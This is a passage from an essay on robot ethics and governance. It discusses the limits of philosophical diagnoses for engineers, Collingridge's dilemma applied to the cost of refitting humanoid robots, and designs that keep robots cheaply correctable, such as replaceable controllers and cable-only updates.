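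Engineers can also rarely work out what to build from philosophers' diagnoses. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot babysitter when a child asks for ice cream. A rule to do what people ask without harming them does not settle whether the robot should agree, because the answer depends on the child's diet, mood and upbringing. The choice is harder still for an armed robot that sees one person about to shoot another and cannot tell which of them is dangerous. The article concludes that designers would have to solve all of ethics before they could guarantee ethical behaviour.

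But designers can reduce the risk without such a guarantee. They can leave the babysitter unarmed and limit the strength of its hands without settling any dispute about ethics. Some of the philosophers, though not Heidegger, also offer practical guidance as well as a diagnosis. A company could use Bryson's rule to decide what not to build, and an inspector could apply the tracing condition by asking who understands a robot and accepts responsibility for it.

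The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Suppose fitting a safer controller to a humanoid costs $1,000. Refitting the roughly 58,000 humanoids that makers had shipped by September 2026 would cost $58 million, but nobody can yet say which change would matter most. Refitting 1.3 million would cost $1.3 billion, and by then their owners might be unable to spare them.

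Philosophers cannot remove this dilemma by thinking harder about the future. Warwick foresaw military pressure to automate, but neither he nor his critics predicted well what AI systems would be like. Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply after discovering a mistake. For humanoids, that would favour replaceable controllers, several independent suppliers and enough trained people to manage without the robots for a while. It would also favour software that is easy to update, but an attacker can use the same update channel. One compromise is RAND's proposal to update robots by cable at an authorised charging station.
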